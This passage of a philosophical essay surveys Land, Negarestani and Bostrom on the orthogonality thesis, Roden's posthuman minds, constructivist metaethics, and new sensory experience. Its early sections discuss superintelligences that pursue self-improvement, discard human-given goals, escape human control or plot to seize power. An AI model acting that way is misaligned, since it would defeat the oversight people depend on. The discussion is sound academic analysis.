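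In *Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude*, a reply to the 2025 essay, the artist Grégory Chatonsky puts more weight on how tools affect their users. He describes writing a novel in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. He typed a sentence, had the model continue it, and chose among the results. By the end, he could no longer tell his own sentences from the machine's. He adds that no author was ever self-sufficient, because writers have always depended on notebooks, dictionaries and what they have read. If he is right, technology can alter how people think well before anyone reaches Negarestani's first stage. People can still criticise the changes afterwards, but with minds the changes have already affected.

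### Land on intelligence for its own sake

The 2025 essay is mainly an attack on the British philosopher Nick Land, whose work influenced Negarestani's first book. Land thinks capitalism and technology are producing an intelligence that will go beyond human understanding, and he does not expect humanity to survive it. He also thinks this intelligence will pursue its own growth and discard whatever aims humans give it.

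Land rejects what Bostrom named the *orthogonality thesis*, the view that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. For example, a machine far cleverer than any human might care only about making as many paperclips as possible. If the thesis is true, the machine's intelligence would not by itself give it other aims, but such a machine may still be unlikely.

As Le presents it, Land's argument goes roughly like this:

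1. An agent needs intelligence to achieve any goal.
2. So anyone who wants a goal also wants intelligence.
3. A mind that understood itself fully would see that intelligence was what it had really wanted all along.
4. It would then put everything it had into becoming more intelligent.

Bostrom accepts something close to the first two steps. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that agents with very different final goals would usually have reason to improve their own thinking, because this would help them achieve those goals. But the third step doesn't follow. Suppose a woman wants to sail round the world, and learns navigation and engine repair, which would be useful on any voyage. If she keeps taking courses until she is too old to sail, she has failed to get what she wanted, rather than discovered that she really wanted something else. Similarly, the paperclip machine would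 stop improving its mind once it could make more paperclips by using the same resources to buy wire.

Le adds that humans can choose their own goals, so it would be arrogant to think a superior mind could not. But minds that change their goals are compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only that intelligence alone does not determine which goals a mind ends up with.

Land could defend his view by appealing to survival. Le says that a mind that failed to improve itself would probably be "selected out of existence". If so, the minds that survive might care about little except their own growth. Negarestani replies that surviving doesn't make anything right or true, and that what survives depends on its surroundings, which people can partly remake. For example, a factory that prospers by ignoring pollution laws may go bankrupt if the government starts enforcing them.

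Land's main example of intelligence without discussion is Bitcoin. Its shared ledger, the blockchain, settles which payments are genuine without a bank or a debate. Le takes this to show that exchanging reasons is only one form of intelligence, and not the most reliable. The ledger stops people from spending the same coin twice, but they still have to argue about whether a seller cheated a buyer, or whether anyone ought to use Bitcoin.

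Negarestani also accuses Land of contradicting himself. If capitalism increases intelligence whatever people do, there is no point in urging them to help, and if it depends on their help, their choices matter. This isn't quite a contradiction, because Land could think people can speed the process up but not stop it, though he would still have to give them a reason to want it sooner.

Negarestani doubts that a real AGI would be stuck with a foolish goal, because he thinks that if a machine could use concepts, reason about what to do and act independently, its ideals would be open to correction by reason. *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist* (Moynihan 2019), a sympathetic review, explains this as a disagreement about what intelligence is, in which Negarestani sees it as the power to be correct and people who worry about paperclip machines see it as mere power. But redefining intelligence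 doesn't remove the worry, because a machine that never questioned its goal might still outwit everyone, even though it would not be intelligent in Negarestani's sense. If it did question its goal, it might adopt one that humans would like even less, unless good reasoning leads every mind to similar values.

### Roden on minds nobody can describe in advance

According to a 2019 essay in Triple Ampersand, Land regards the machinic as inaccessible to the human subject. If so, it is hard to see how he can know that machine minds will want more intelligence rather than something no human has thought of. The philosopher David Roden is more cautious and thinks there may be posthuman minds about which we can say almost nothing until they exist.

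In *Posthuman Life* (2014), Roden defines posthumans by their *disconnection* from humanity. They would be descendants of humans, or of things humans had made, that had become able to act outside the network of people, institutions and machines that makes up human society. His *disconnection thesis* does not specify their psychology, so a machine that escaped human control and maintained itself would count as posthuman even if it had neither language nor anything else we would recognise as thought. We might have to make posthumans, or become posthuman ourselves, to find out what they were like.

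He is also cautious because people don't fully understand even their own experience just by having it. Someone can see that two very similar shades of red are different when they are side by side, but be unable to say a minute later which one she is looking at. If we know our own minds this imperfectly, looking inward is unlikely to tell us what every possible mind must be like.

Negarestani compares talk of wholly alien minds to the kind of theology that describes God only by saying what God is not. He points out that stories about superintelligence usually give it goals, plans and a wish to improve itself. He argues that these require self-knowledge, which requires language and other minds. This is a good reply to anyone who says that a machine will be utterly unlike us and then predicts that it will plot to seize power. It is less effective against Roden, who assumes only that posthumans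 can act independently. Even so, anything that acts can presumably succeed or fail, so Roden's posthumans may have at least that much in common with us.

Roden's caution also makes it hard to decide whether to create such minds. If nobody can know in advance what a posthuman life would be like, nobody can say whether it would be better or worse than a human one. People could try small changes first and see how they turned out, as in Negarestani's second stage. But the less a new mind resembled anything they had tried, the less they could learn about it from those experiments.

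## The view that what is better depends on an agent's projects

Nobody can say much in advance about Roden's posthumans, but each of them could presumably succeed or fail at whatever it was trying to do. Some philosophers think this is the only kind of standard. They hold that one thing is better than another only from the standpoint of an agent who already cares about something, so a creature that cared about nothing could never go wrong.

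Philosophers who hold this view disagree about where an agent's caring comes from. The French existentialists Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir say it comes from free choice. Williams starts from the motives a person has, chosen or not, and Sharon Street starts from a person's own judgements about what she has reason to do. These differences affect how an agent can be mistaken, and what anyone can say to an agent whose aims are vile.

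### Sartre and Beauvoir on choosing values

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Sartre describes a crag that is an obstacle to someone who wants to move it but useful to someone who wants to climb it for the view. Apart from any project, the crag is neither a help nor a hindrance. Sartre thinks people bring all values into the world in this way, by taking up projects, and that no value outside their choices can justify those choices.

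Sartre's best-known example comes from a lecture he gave in Paris in 1945. During the German occupation, a student had asked him for advice. The student's brother had died in the fighting of 1940, and he wanted to join the Free French forces in England, but his mother had only him to live for. Sartre thought no moral theory could settle the choice. The Christian rule to love his neighbour didn't settle whether to put his mother or his fellow soldiers first. He couldn't rely on his feelings either, because only staying would prove that he loved his mother enough to stay. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose.

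The philosopher Charles Taylor later objected that this example counts against Sartre. The student is torn because his mother and his country both have a claim on him before he decides. If his choice created those claims, he could end the dilemma by choosing that one didn't matter. Sartre could reply that the claims come from projects the student took up long ago, such as being a good son. But few people can remember choosing to care about their mothers, so "choice" would have to mean something much less deliberate than it seems to in the story.

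On Sartre's view, a person can go wrong by pretending that he had no choice. If the student stays at home and says that sons have to, he is in what Sartre calls *bad faith*. But someone could avoid bad faith and still choose cruelty, knowing that the choice is his.

In *The Ethics of Ambiguity* (1947), Beauvoir tries to show that this would be a mistake too, because people who will their own freedom must also will the freedom of others. Her argument goes roughly like this:

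1. Things have value only because people freely take up projects.
2. So anyone who wants her projects to be worth something has to want the freedom they come from.
3. A project reaches into a future that its owner can't fill by herself. It comes to something only if other people are free to respond to it, use it or carry it on.
4. So she has to want other people to be free as well.

The third step fits a novelist well. She wants readers who could have put the book down, and praise from people who would go to prison for criticising her means little to her. Beauvoir still thought people could rightly use force against those who used their freedom to oppress others.

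The argument gives the novelist a reason to want free readers, but it is less clear why she needs everyone to be free, including miners on another continent who will never see her book. A hermit who wants only to perfect his own prayers may need even less from other people. Korsgaard had a similar difficulty getting from the value of one's own humanity to the value of a stranger's. Beauvoir partly addresses this difficulty by pointing out how much most projects depend on other people, but the degree of dependence varies with the project.

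### Williams on reasons and ground projects

In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Williams argues that a person has a reason to do something only if they could reach it by sound deliberation from their existing motives. His example comes from a Henry James story about Owen Wingrave, a young man from a family of soldiers. In Williams's version, Owen's father insists that Owen has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors did. But Owen hates everything about military life, and sound deliberation from what he cares about would not lead him to enlist. Williams thinks the father's claim is therefore false.

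People can still be wrong about their reasons. A man who wants a gin and tonic may think a bottle of petrol contains gin and be about to mix it with tonic. He believes he has a reason to drink the mixture, but he has none. Deliberation can also give people reasons they didn't know they had. A woman who has always dreaded retirement might picture an ordinary Tuesday without work in detail and find that she would love it.

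In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Williams uses *ground project* to mean a commitment that gives a person a reason to go on living. It may be ordinary, such as bringing up a child, and she may notice how much depends on it only when she is about to lose it. Williams concludes that it can be unreasonable to ask someone to give up such a project for the general good, because without it she might not care what happened in the world, including whether the general good was served.

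Sartre's student seems to have two ground projects. On Williams's view, he doesn't create either of them by choosing, and he may lose something essential whichever he chooses.

The view has an uncomfortable consequence, which Williams accepted. In his example, a man treats his wife badly, and nothing he cares about would lead him to stop. Williams says we can call him ungrateful, selfish and brutal, but we can't say he has a reason to be nicer to her. Many people want to add that he does have a reason and fails to see it, but Williams doubted that this would add anything to the other criticisms.

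### Street's constructivism

Street, a constructivist like Korsgaard, bases her theory of what reasons are on a similar idea. She holds that a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that they have that reason would survive scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, calls Williams and Street "Humean" constructivists, after David Hume. Williams and Street both think that two people may have no reasons in common if their starting values differ enough.

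Williams starts from the things that move a person, including desires, habits of feeling and loyalties. Street starts instead from what a person *judges* she has reason to do, so a craving she regards as worthless doesn't by itself give her a reason.

*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes how Street's theory leaves room for mistakes. If a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and the only way to do so is by plane, she has a reason to take a plane even if she hasn't realized it. Street thinks that judging an end worth pursuing involves judging that one has reason to take the necessary means. If the woman fully understood that she had to fly and still said she had no reason to, she would not really be judging that she must get to Rome.

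Some judgements also take priority over others. A man thinks he has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chilli, and also to live a long and healthy life, but the chilli contains nuts and he is allergic to them. His judgement about his health takes priority because it is tied to many other things he cares about, so he has reason not to eat the chilli.

This makes the theory less permissive than it sounds, since most people probably do a good deal that is wrong by their own values. It also makes it important to explain what "following from" a point of view means. Street gives an informal account, and Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, try to improve on it by stating the conditions under which sentences with "ought" are true. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, doubts the theory's supposed strengths, including its ability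 to allow for mistakes without assuming that anything in particular is worth valuing.

### The consistent Caligula

The real Caligula probably had plenty of reasons to be kinder. He presumably wanted to stay alive and in power, and officers of his guard murdered him in 41 CE. Philosophers therefore imagine a Caligula who values torturing people for fun above everything else, has no false beliefs, and has no other values that count against torturing them.

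Street says that this man has conclusive reasons to torture people, because his judgement that he should do so survives scrutiny from the standpoint of everything else he values, and there is no further standard it has to meet.

Her theory gives the opposite answer for the rest of us. Our reasons depend on our practical point of view, and almost everyone's includes a horror of torture. We therefore have excellent reasons to stop him, lock him up and protect his victims, even if he has made no mistake.

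Korsgaard thinks her argument from agency shows that he *has* made a mistake. Walden describes her dispute with Street as partly about "practical reason as such", the general capacity to deliberate that plays some part in nearly everything a rational agent does. Korsgaard thinks this capacity by itself commits an agent to morality.

Korsgaard describes an agent who steps back from all her practical identities and asks why she should value anything. Korsgaard thinks the agent needs an answer and finds it in the value of her own humanity. Street thinks the question has no answer, because the agent has set aside every value she could use to settle it. It is like asking whether a room is big enough without having any use for it in mind. An agent can always question one value in light of others, but she can't question all of them at once. So if none of Caligula's starting values support valuing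 humanity, no amount of reflection commits him to valuing it.

The reply seems right about the question, but Korsgaard's conclusion could still be true for another reason, because valuing anything might involve valuing oneself as the one who values it. This is doubtful, since an intelligent ant might think that only the colony mattered and that its own power to reflect was useful in the way good jaws are, and that view seems consistent.

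Critics often object that theories like Street's give Caligula a reason to torture, and may give no reason to save a drowning child to someone who sees none, even when he would lose nothing by it. Sepielli, in *How Relativism Got Meta*, asks whether it isn't strange for the moral quality of an assault to depend on what some third person in another time and place thinks. On Street's theory, the attacker's reasons depend on his own values, not those of a distant onlooker. That is little improvement for the victim, since her suffering gives him a reason to stop only if his values make it one.

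Someone might worry even more about our own reasons, because it seems that if we all stopped caring about torture, we would no longer have any reason to prevent it. Street can answer that we have to judge that possibility by our present values, which would count it as a catastrophe and give us reason to avoid becoming people who didn't mind torture. This is a good answer, but Caligula could use the same argument against becoming kind.

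A moral realist can say that Caligula is overlooking something, but if Caligula is as consistent as he is in the story, telling him so will not change what he does. The realist can still hold that Caligula would be wrong, and his victims right, even if everybody agreed with him. Many people care a great deal about being able to hold this, and Street's view does not allow it.

### Pain on future Tuesdays

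Street's view is harder to defend when the victim is the agent himself. Parfit (1984) describes a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, although he knows how much the Tuesday operation will hurt, that he will be the one in pain, and that the names of the days are only a convention.

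Parfit thinks this is irrational, because the fact that agony will fall on a Tuesday "is no reason for preferring it". He objects to drawing an arbitrary line between equally bad pains, not to strange desires as such. He thinks it isn't irrational to love cold showers or hate the sound of squeaking chalk, and he calls the wish that there should be parsley on the moon "an excellent whim". Another of his imaginary men cares half as much about anything more than a year away, so he prefers three weeks of pain in thirteen months' time to two weeks in eleven. A third gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his house and ignores those a quarter of a mile further on. Parfit thinks these are crude versions of attitudes many people have, such as caring more about the near future.

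Street defended the man's rationality in a 2009 paper. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to it, reports that she distinguishes two ways to imagine him. In one, his preferences change at midnight, so he spends Monday making sure the operation will go ahead and Tuesday trying to get out of it. He is so divided that he is almost two people sharing a body, and what seems wrong may be that one is mistreating the other.

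In the other case, his attitude stays the same all week. On Tuesday, he regards his pain with detachment, like a monk who stays calm on hot coals. Street calls this man Indy. He is odd, but he doesn't suffer on Tuesdays as we would, and it's no longer obvious that he is irrational.

The blog post objects that Indy's pains on Tuesday feel different from his pains on other days, so he may simply be avoiding suffering as most people do. In a dungeon with no calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. A better test would use a man who cares about Tuesday as such. He would choose between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, after someone has tricked him into thinking it is Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational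 as Parfit said.

Street could accept that he would choose the intense suffering and deny that he is making a mistake, as she does with Caligula. On that Tuesday, though, the man will be screaming and desperate for the pain to stop. She might say that his desperation depends on a false belief about what day it is, much as Williams's drinker is wrong about what is in the bottle. But it is hard to believe that someone in agony has no reason to want it to end because he is wrong about the day.

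She could also say that wanting pain to stop is already a way of valuing its end. The man's general policy about Tuesdays would then conflict with one of his own values, so he would be wrong by his own standards. This seems to be her better option. It would mean that Parfit's man is irrational only because he is inconsistent, and that a consistent version of him would have to be much more like Indy.

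### When judgements conflict

*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* gives a more everyday case. At a café, you judge that you ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also that you ought to have the salad rather than the soup. You know you can't have both. You have firmly reached two opposite conclusions, so you aren't undecided.

Street thinks judgements that conflict this openly are not really judgements, so neither gives you a reason. And unlike the man with the chilli, you have no deeper commitment that favours one side. So it seems you have no reason to have the soup and none to have the salad, although both are cheap, filling and nice.

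You judged earlier that you ought to have lunch, but Street's rule about means and ends covers only *necessary* means, and you could have lunch without the soup or without the salad. She could extend the rule to anything that would be enough to achieve your end. But then, if you ought to relieve your hunger, you would have some reason to kill yourself, since that would relieve it. Some philosophers accept that there is such a reason and say it is extremely weak. This is awkward for Street, because most people firmly judge that they have no reason at all to kill themselves to relieve hunger, and her theory is supposed to respect their firm judgements.

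The paper allows that Street's original rule gives you a reason to have *either the soup or the salad*, if those are the only ways to have lunch. That seems to be most of what you need, since you can then toss a coin. But it leaves out the ordinary thought that the soup is nice, and that this counts in its favour however confused you are. Someone who finds that thought obvious even about soup will probably also think that the badness of torture doesn't depend on what Caligula thinks of it.

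Conflicts between people are harder to settle, because they have no tie-breaker, such as a coin toss, that both will accept. Under Street's theory, two consistent agents who want opposite things can each have conclusive reason to defeat the other. They can look for shared values, bargain, or fight. Williams's visitors and resisters may be in this position.

### Velleman on reasons within a community

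The philosopher David Velleman, in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, accepts that reasons depend on a standpoint, but he takes that standpoint to be a community's shared way of life. He starts by observing that people have lived by incompatible moral norms and that nobody has shown one set to be valid for everyone. Without claiming to prove relativism, he then asks how a merely local morality could have any authority.

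Velleman begins his answer with an example about directions. If he is walking down Fifth Avenue and asks the way to Washington Square, "straight ahead" is a complete and correct answer. Being told that the square is straight ahead of David Velleman at noon on New Year's Day 2020 would not help him unless he also knew that he was Velleman and what time and day it was. Directions guide people only from where they are, so there can't be correct directions from no position at all.

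Velleman thinks reasons work in the same way. He supposes that the Kikuyu permit female circumcision and the Mbuti forbid it. An anthropologist might write "It is wrong for the Mbuti" without telling anyone what to do, but a Mbuti who says "It is wrong" to another Mbuti is telling them what to do. The Kikuyu who says it isn't wrong and the Mbuti who says it is may both be right, although they disagree about how to treat girls.

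Velleman compares the force of reasons to weight. A rock is heavy only where gravity pulls on it. Similarly, he argues, a fact has weight as a reason only where people feel the pull of living with others, which requires them to understand one another quickly. They do this by coming to share ways of thinking, feeling and acting. In Greenwich Village, the fact that someone is a widely cited scholar is a reason to admire her. The fact that people there admire scholars gives that reason its weight, but is not a further reason.

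This makes dissent hard to justify. Someone in a community that admires the rich can say that everyone there admires the wrong people, but Velleman thinks her justification fails unless it eventually leads back to attitudes that are ordinary in that community. An opponent of slavery in a slave-owning town could often appeal to something her neighbours already cared about, such as not separating mothers from their children. If she couldn't, Velleman would have to say that she had no justification, which seems to confuse having a good reason with being able to convey it to her neighbours.

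He also says that outsiders can't tell a Kikuyu mother that she has reason to spare her daughter unless they can find that reason within the Kikuyu way of life, though he is hopeful that they might. He admits that he simplifies by writing as if everyone belonged to exactly one community. This matters because the mother may also belong to a church or profession that condemns the practice, and his theory doesn't settle which community supplies her reasons.

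More surprisingly for a relativist, Velleman thinks some ways of life are more advanced than others, and not just from somebody's perspective. He borrows Street's distinction between *universal* norms, which would hold independently of any perspective, and *ubiquitous* norms, which hold separately within every perspective. He denies that there are any universal norms. But since people everywhere develop a way of life in order to understand one another, he thinks every community can do this more or less well.

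The standard isn't a moral one, but Velleman expects communities that meet it to be recognisably moral, because people who need to coordinate tend to settle on what benefits them all. Two people in a boat with one oar each will go round in circles unless they put in equal effort, so neither gains by leaving the work to the other. But galley slaves also row together, and they do it for someone else's benefit. Velleman grants that a way of life can be recognisably moral and still be appalling.

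His theory probably treats Caligula differently than Street's does. A lone Caligula would be so hard for anyone to understand that his love of torture might give him little reason to torture anyone, however consistent he was. He would have much more reason to if he lived among people who had all learned to enjoy watching it.

### Whether the theory applies to itself

Street thinks that almost no conclusion about reasons holds for every possible agent, but she makes an exception for constructivism itself, which she takes to be "ubiquitous" in Velleman's sense. She bases this on an argument from evolution, which is supposed to force realists either to accept constructivism or to admit that most of their value judgements are probably false. She thinks this argument succeeds from every practical point of view.

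Guardo argues that Street can't consistently say this. The argument depends on two rules about belief. People who accept claims that together make a conclusion very likely should accept that it is very likely, and they should judge scientific hypotheses by virtues such as simplicity and explanatory power. But Street is a constructivist about reasons for belief too, so on her view these rules apply to someone only if they follow from that person's own standards.

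Guardo imagines a woman called Shannon who believes what her evidence makes likely, except when a conclusion would leave her severely depressed. One such conclusion is that her values probably have nothing to do with the truth, so by her own standards she can avoid it and remain a realist. She is peculiar, but she still counts as someone who holds beliefs. Street therefore has to give up either her constructivism about belief or the claim that every agent has conclusive reason to accept constructivism. Guardo would give up the second.

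This does little to weaken the case against actual realists. They accept both rules, so Street's evolutionary argument works against them if it is otherwise sound. But Street also wanted the exception to answer another objection. If constructivism is itself a judgement about reasons, it is true only relative to a point of view, and a realist could dismiss it as not true relative to her own.

Guardo answers that constructivism is a theory about what makes judgements about an agent's reasons true, not itself a judgement about what any particular agent has reason to do. In the same way, the claim that people are tall only in comparison with some group isn't a judgement about anyone's height, and it doesn't need a comparison group of its own. This answer seems right, and it saves the theory from being trivial. It also means that constructivism could be true even if some possible thinkers, such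 as Shannon, had no reason to believe it.

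## Can a mind take up a form of experience it was not born with?

Guardo's Shannon has peculiar standards of belief, but a reader can work out fairly easily how things look to her. This is much harder with a creature that has different senses. Bostrom and Negarestani hope people will one day have experiences no human has had. Whether they could depends partly on what it takes to have or understand a foreign experience, and partly on what happens when people try. Some people have learned to find their way by echo, and a few have seen a colour outside the ordinary human range.

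A person can gain new knowledge or a new ability without gaining a new form of experience. A man with no sense of smell can learn which flowers are fragrant and carry a detector that warns him of gas leaks, but he still smells nothing.

### Nagel's bat

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, first published in 1974, Nagel (2024) says that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself. He doesn't mean that its experience resembles anything in ours. He chose bats because few people doubt that they, as mammals, have experiences, and because their main sense is unlike any of ours. Most bats make high-pitched shrieks, and their brains compare each shriek with its echoes. This lets them judge distance, size, shape, motion and texture about as precisely as we can by sight.

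Nagel thinks we can't imagine what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Our imagination works with material from our own experience, and we can't reach the bat's experience by adding to that material, subtracting from it or altering it. Someone who pictures himself with webbed arms, poor eyesight and a mouth full of insects, spending the day upside down in an attic, learns only what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat does. Even if he were going to turn into a bat gradually, nothing in him now would let him imagine the later stages.

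We can still describe the bat's experience in outline. It perceives things ahead of it in three dimensions, and it presumably feels some kind of pain, fear, hunger and lust. But we can't imagine the specific character of these experiences. Nagel thinks we would be wrong to doubt that they have one. Intelligent Martians might find our experience equally unimaginable, and if they concluded that there is nothing in particular it is like to be human, we would know they were mistaken.

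Nagel treats a point of view as a type that similar creatures share, which is why one person can often know what another is feeling. He doesn't think an experience is private to the one creature that has it. He says we don't yet understand how physical accounts of the mind could be true, not that they are false. In the preface to the 2024 edition, he complains that readers take him to put consciousness beyond the reach of science, when he thinks science has to expand to include it.

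The argument limits what people can imagine using their present experience, but it doesn't show that their experience couldn't change and give them new material to imagine with. Nagel doubts that it means anything to suppose that *he* could have a bat's nervous system, which is one difficulty with the idea of becoming a bat and then returning to describe it. Another is that the person would have to remember the bat's experiences with a human brain. Someone who gained only a small part of a bat's sense might avoid both problems. In a footnote, Nagel mentions that some blind people detect nearby objects with vocal clicks or taps of a cane. He says that someone who knew what this was like could perhaps roughly imagine having a bat's much finer sonar.

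### Finding a door by its echo

Thaler, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance*, tested how well eight blind people could detect changes in distance by echolocation. All eight had used mouth clicks every day for more than three years. They could detect a change of 3 centimetres when a disc was half a metre away, and 7 centimetres when it was a metre and a half away. They clicked more loudly and more often when the echo was weaker.

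Beginners can learn echolocation too. In *Human click-based echolocation*, Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021) trained twelve blind and fourteen sighted people, aged 21 to 79, in twenty sessions over ten weeks. In each session they judged the sizes of discs and the angle of a board, found their way through computer mazes built from recorded echoes, and spent half an hour using clicks to get around real places.

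The trainees got the angle of the board right 38 per cent of the time at the start and 69 per cent by the end, when guessing would have given 25 per cent. Over the first fourteen sessions, their average time to get through a maze fell from 119 seconds to 48. They later did about as well in new mazes as in familiar ones, so they hadn't just memorised the routes. The blind trainees had no advantage over the sighted ones, who did slightly better on some tests, perhaps because they were younger. The trainees came close to blind experts on several measures, but only four or five experts took the board and maze tests, and the experts judged the board from further away.

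Three months later, all twelve blind trainees said they could get around better. Ten reported more independence, and ten reported greater wellbeing. Norman and colleagues had no comparison group that learned a different skill, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in wellbeing came from echolocation and how much from mastering something difficult.

One man in the survey used to bang his head on a kitchen cupboard door when someone left it open. Now, he says, he uses the click and "I can just hear it." He seems to mean that he hears the door itself, without working out from an echo that it is there. If so, his experience has changed along with his ability, much as someone who learns a language starts to hear words instead of noises. One remark over the telephone is weak evidence, though. He also still describes what he does as hearing, so he has probably widened a sense he already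 had.

Brain scans raise the possibility that the change goes deeper. Norman, Hartley and Thaler (2024), in *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults*, scanned the same trainees before and after the course while they listened to recorded clicks. In blind and sighted people taken together, echoes produced more activity after training in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The scans can't show that the trainees had begun to experience echoes as sight, because a brain area might take on a new task without producing the same kind of experience as before. The gain also seems to have been quite specific. Thaler and Norman (2021), in *No effect of 10-week training in click-based echolocation on auditory localization*, report that the training did not improve blind people's ability to locate ordinary sounds.

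The course clearly gave people a new ability and probably some new experience. It didn't teach them what it is like to be a bat. A sighted philosopher who took it would be better placed to guess than Nagel was in 1974, but nobody could check the guess.

### A colour outside the ordinary range

Colour offers clearer evidence of a new experience. Most people have three kinds of cone, the cells in the eye that make colour vision possible. They are called L, M and S because they respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. The range of the M cones overlaps with the others, so ordinary light that excites M cones always excites L or S cones too, and the brain never receives a signal from M cones alone.

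In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) tried to produce that signal with a system they call Oz. They first mapped one to two thousand cones in each person's eye and identified each cone's type. A laser then delivered about 100,000 tiny doses of light a second to chosen cones while the system tracked eye movements.

Five people looked at a square of the resulting colour, which the researchers named *olo*. The square looked almost twice as wide as the full moon and appeared slightly to one side of where they were looking. They called the colour "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish" and always rated its saturation 4, the top mark, while nearly pure ordinary light of the same hue averaged 2.9.

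People may not use such a scale consistently, so the researchers also asked them to adjust a second light until it matched. The five people made 222 matches across all the colours in the experiment. None of the people could match olo to even the purest ordinary light until they had diluted the olo with white. When the researchers deliberately aimed the laser two cones off target, olo disappeared and people saw roughly the laser's own colour. In another test, people could tell which way a red line pointed against an olo background, but they could only guess when the laser was off target.

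Three of the five subjects had co-written the paper, though they didn't know which condition they were seeing, and the other two belonged to one of the laboratories involved. Fong and colleagues estimate that only a third of the light that cones captured went to the intended cone, so nobody has yet seen pure olo. They also told the subjects to match whichever part of the square looked least like the laser.

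Even so, the matches are good evidence of a new experience, though a modest one. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade. Olo lies beyond the ordinary range instead of in a gap within it, but a person can perhaps get some idea of it by imagining a vivid teal and then making it more vivid. It is hard to see what familiar experience a person could start from to imagine a bat's sonar.

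A bigger change would be to give someone a new dimension of colour. Scientists have used gene therapy to add a third type of cone to adult squirrel monkeys, which then behaved as if they had the three-cone colour vision that most people have. Fong and colleagues suggest using Oz to send signals to a person's brain as if some of their cones contained a new pigment. A red-green colour-blind person might then see the usual range of colours, and someone with ordinary vision might see colours that vary in a way nobody has experienced. If this worked, they could tell us what it was like, which the monkeys couldn't. By Kant's standard, though, even this would not be a new form of sensibility, because they would still see the new colours spread out in space.

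### Knowing about colour without seeing it

People who have never seen colours can know a lot about them. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that someone born blind might pick up facts about colour but would not understand it. Marina Bedny and her colleagues tested a version of this claim in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether two things of the same kind would probably share a colour. Both expected two bananas or two stop signs to match, but not two cars. They also reasoned similarly about invented objects and gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do.

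The blind participants had gained knowledge without the experience. Their knowledge was more than a list of facts, since they could apply it to objects they had never heard of. They presumably acquired much of it by talking to sighted people, so the result is less encouraging about our chances of understanding creatures with whom we share no language.

At the end of his essay, Nagel proposes a similar project. He hopes people could develop an *objective phenomenology*, a way of describing experiences that creatures who couldn't have them would still understand. He would start by trying to explain sight to someone blind from birth. He thinks comparing red to the sound of a trumpet is of little use, but that we might be able to explain the structure of what people see. For example, we could say that orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, and that no colour looks like a mixture of red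 and green in the same way. He expects such explanations to reach "a blank wall" eventually, but Bedny's results suggest that a good deal can be explained before then.

### Concepts nobody could translate

Bedny's blind participants share concepts with sighted people but lack some of their sensations. Could there be minds that shared none of our concepts? Nagel thinks there may be facts that humans could never grasp, even if our species lasted for ever, because our minds can't work with the concepts we would need. The American philosopher Donald Davidson attacks a closely related idea, common among philosophers and anthropologists, that different people have different *conceptual schemes*, or systems of basic concepts. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) links having a scheme to having a language, so two groups have different schemes only if neither can translate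 what the other says. He then argues that we can't make sense of a language that nobody could translate into ours.

Suppose visitors make noises we can't translate at all. To treat the noises as speech, we would have to think the visitors had detailed beliefs and meant to express them. But we couldn't attribute beliefs as detailed as "perseverance keeps honour bright" to them unless we could translate their words. So we seem to have no reason to call the noises a language.

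Davidson admits that this isn't conclusive. He therefore looks for a test of whether something is a language that doesn't depend on translation, and considers two proposals:

- *A language organises the world or our experience.* Davidson says that a person organises a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and it makes no sense to organise a closet apart from the things inside. A language that organised the world would likewise have to pick out things in it. We could then use those things to begin translating.
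- *A language fits the evidence.* A theory that fitted all the evidence there could ever be would simply be true. A foreign scheme would then be one that was largely true but that we could not translate. Davidson thinks we have no idea of what truth would be in such a language, because to say when a foreign sentence is true, we have to state the conditions in our own words.

There might be a language that we could not translate but that others could translate for themselves. Perhaps we could translate Saturnian, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but Plutonian would be too foreign for us. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. He argues that we would have only our own translation of what they told us, and would begin to suspect that it was wrong. That suspicion seems hasty, because if our translations of Saturnian had worked for years on every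 other subject, it would be more reasonable to believe the Saturnians than to throw the translations out.

Davidson also considers languages that we could translate only in part. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and says "Look at that handsome yawl", you will probably assume that he sees the boat correctly and uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. Davidson thinks we always have to interpret people this way. We can't begin to understand strangers without assuming that they are right about most things, a policy he calls *charity*. On this view, we can still disagree with people about plenty of things, but we can't discover that their beliefs or concepts are radically different from ours. He adds that we can't say all speakers share one conceptual scheme either, since we have made no sense of the idea that they might have different ones.

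In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel answers arguments of this kind by imagining people who never develop mentally beyond the age of nine. They could never understand some of what adults understand, but they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing more to understand. Cleverer creatures might likewise understand things that we never could. This seems a good reply to anyone who thinks Davidson has shown that wholly foreign concepts could not exist. Davidson has a stronger case against people who claim to have found such concepts. He points out that the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who wanted to show that Hopi and English could not be matched, used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

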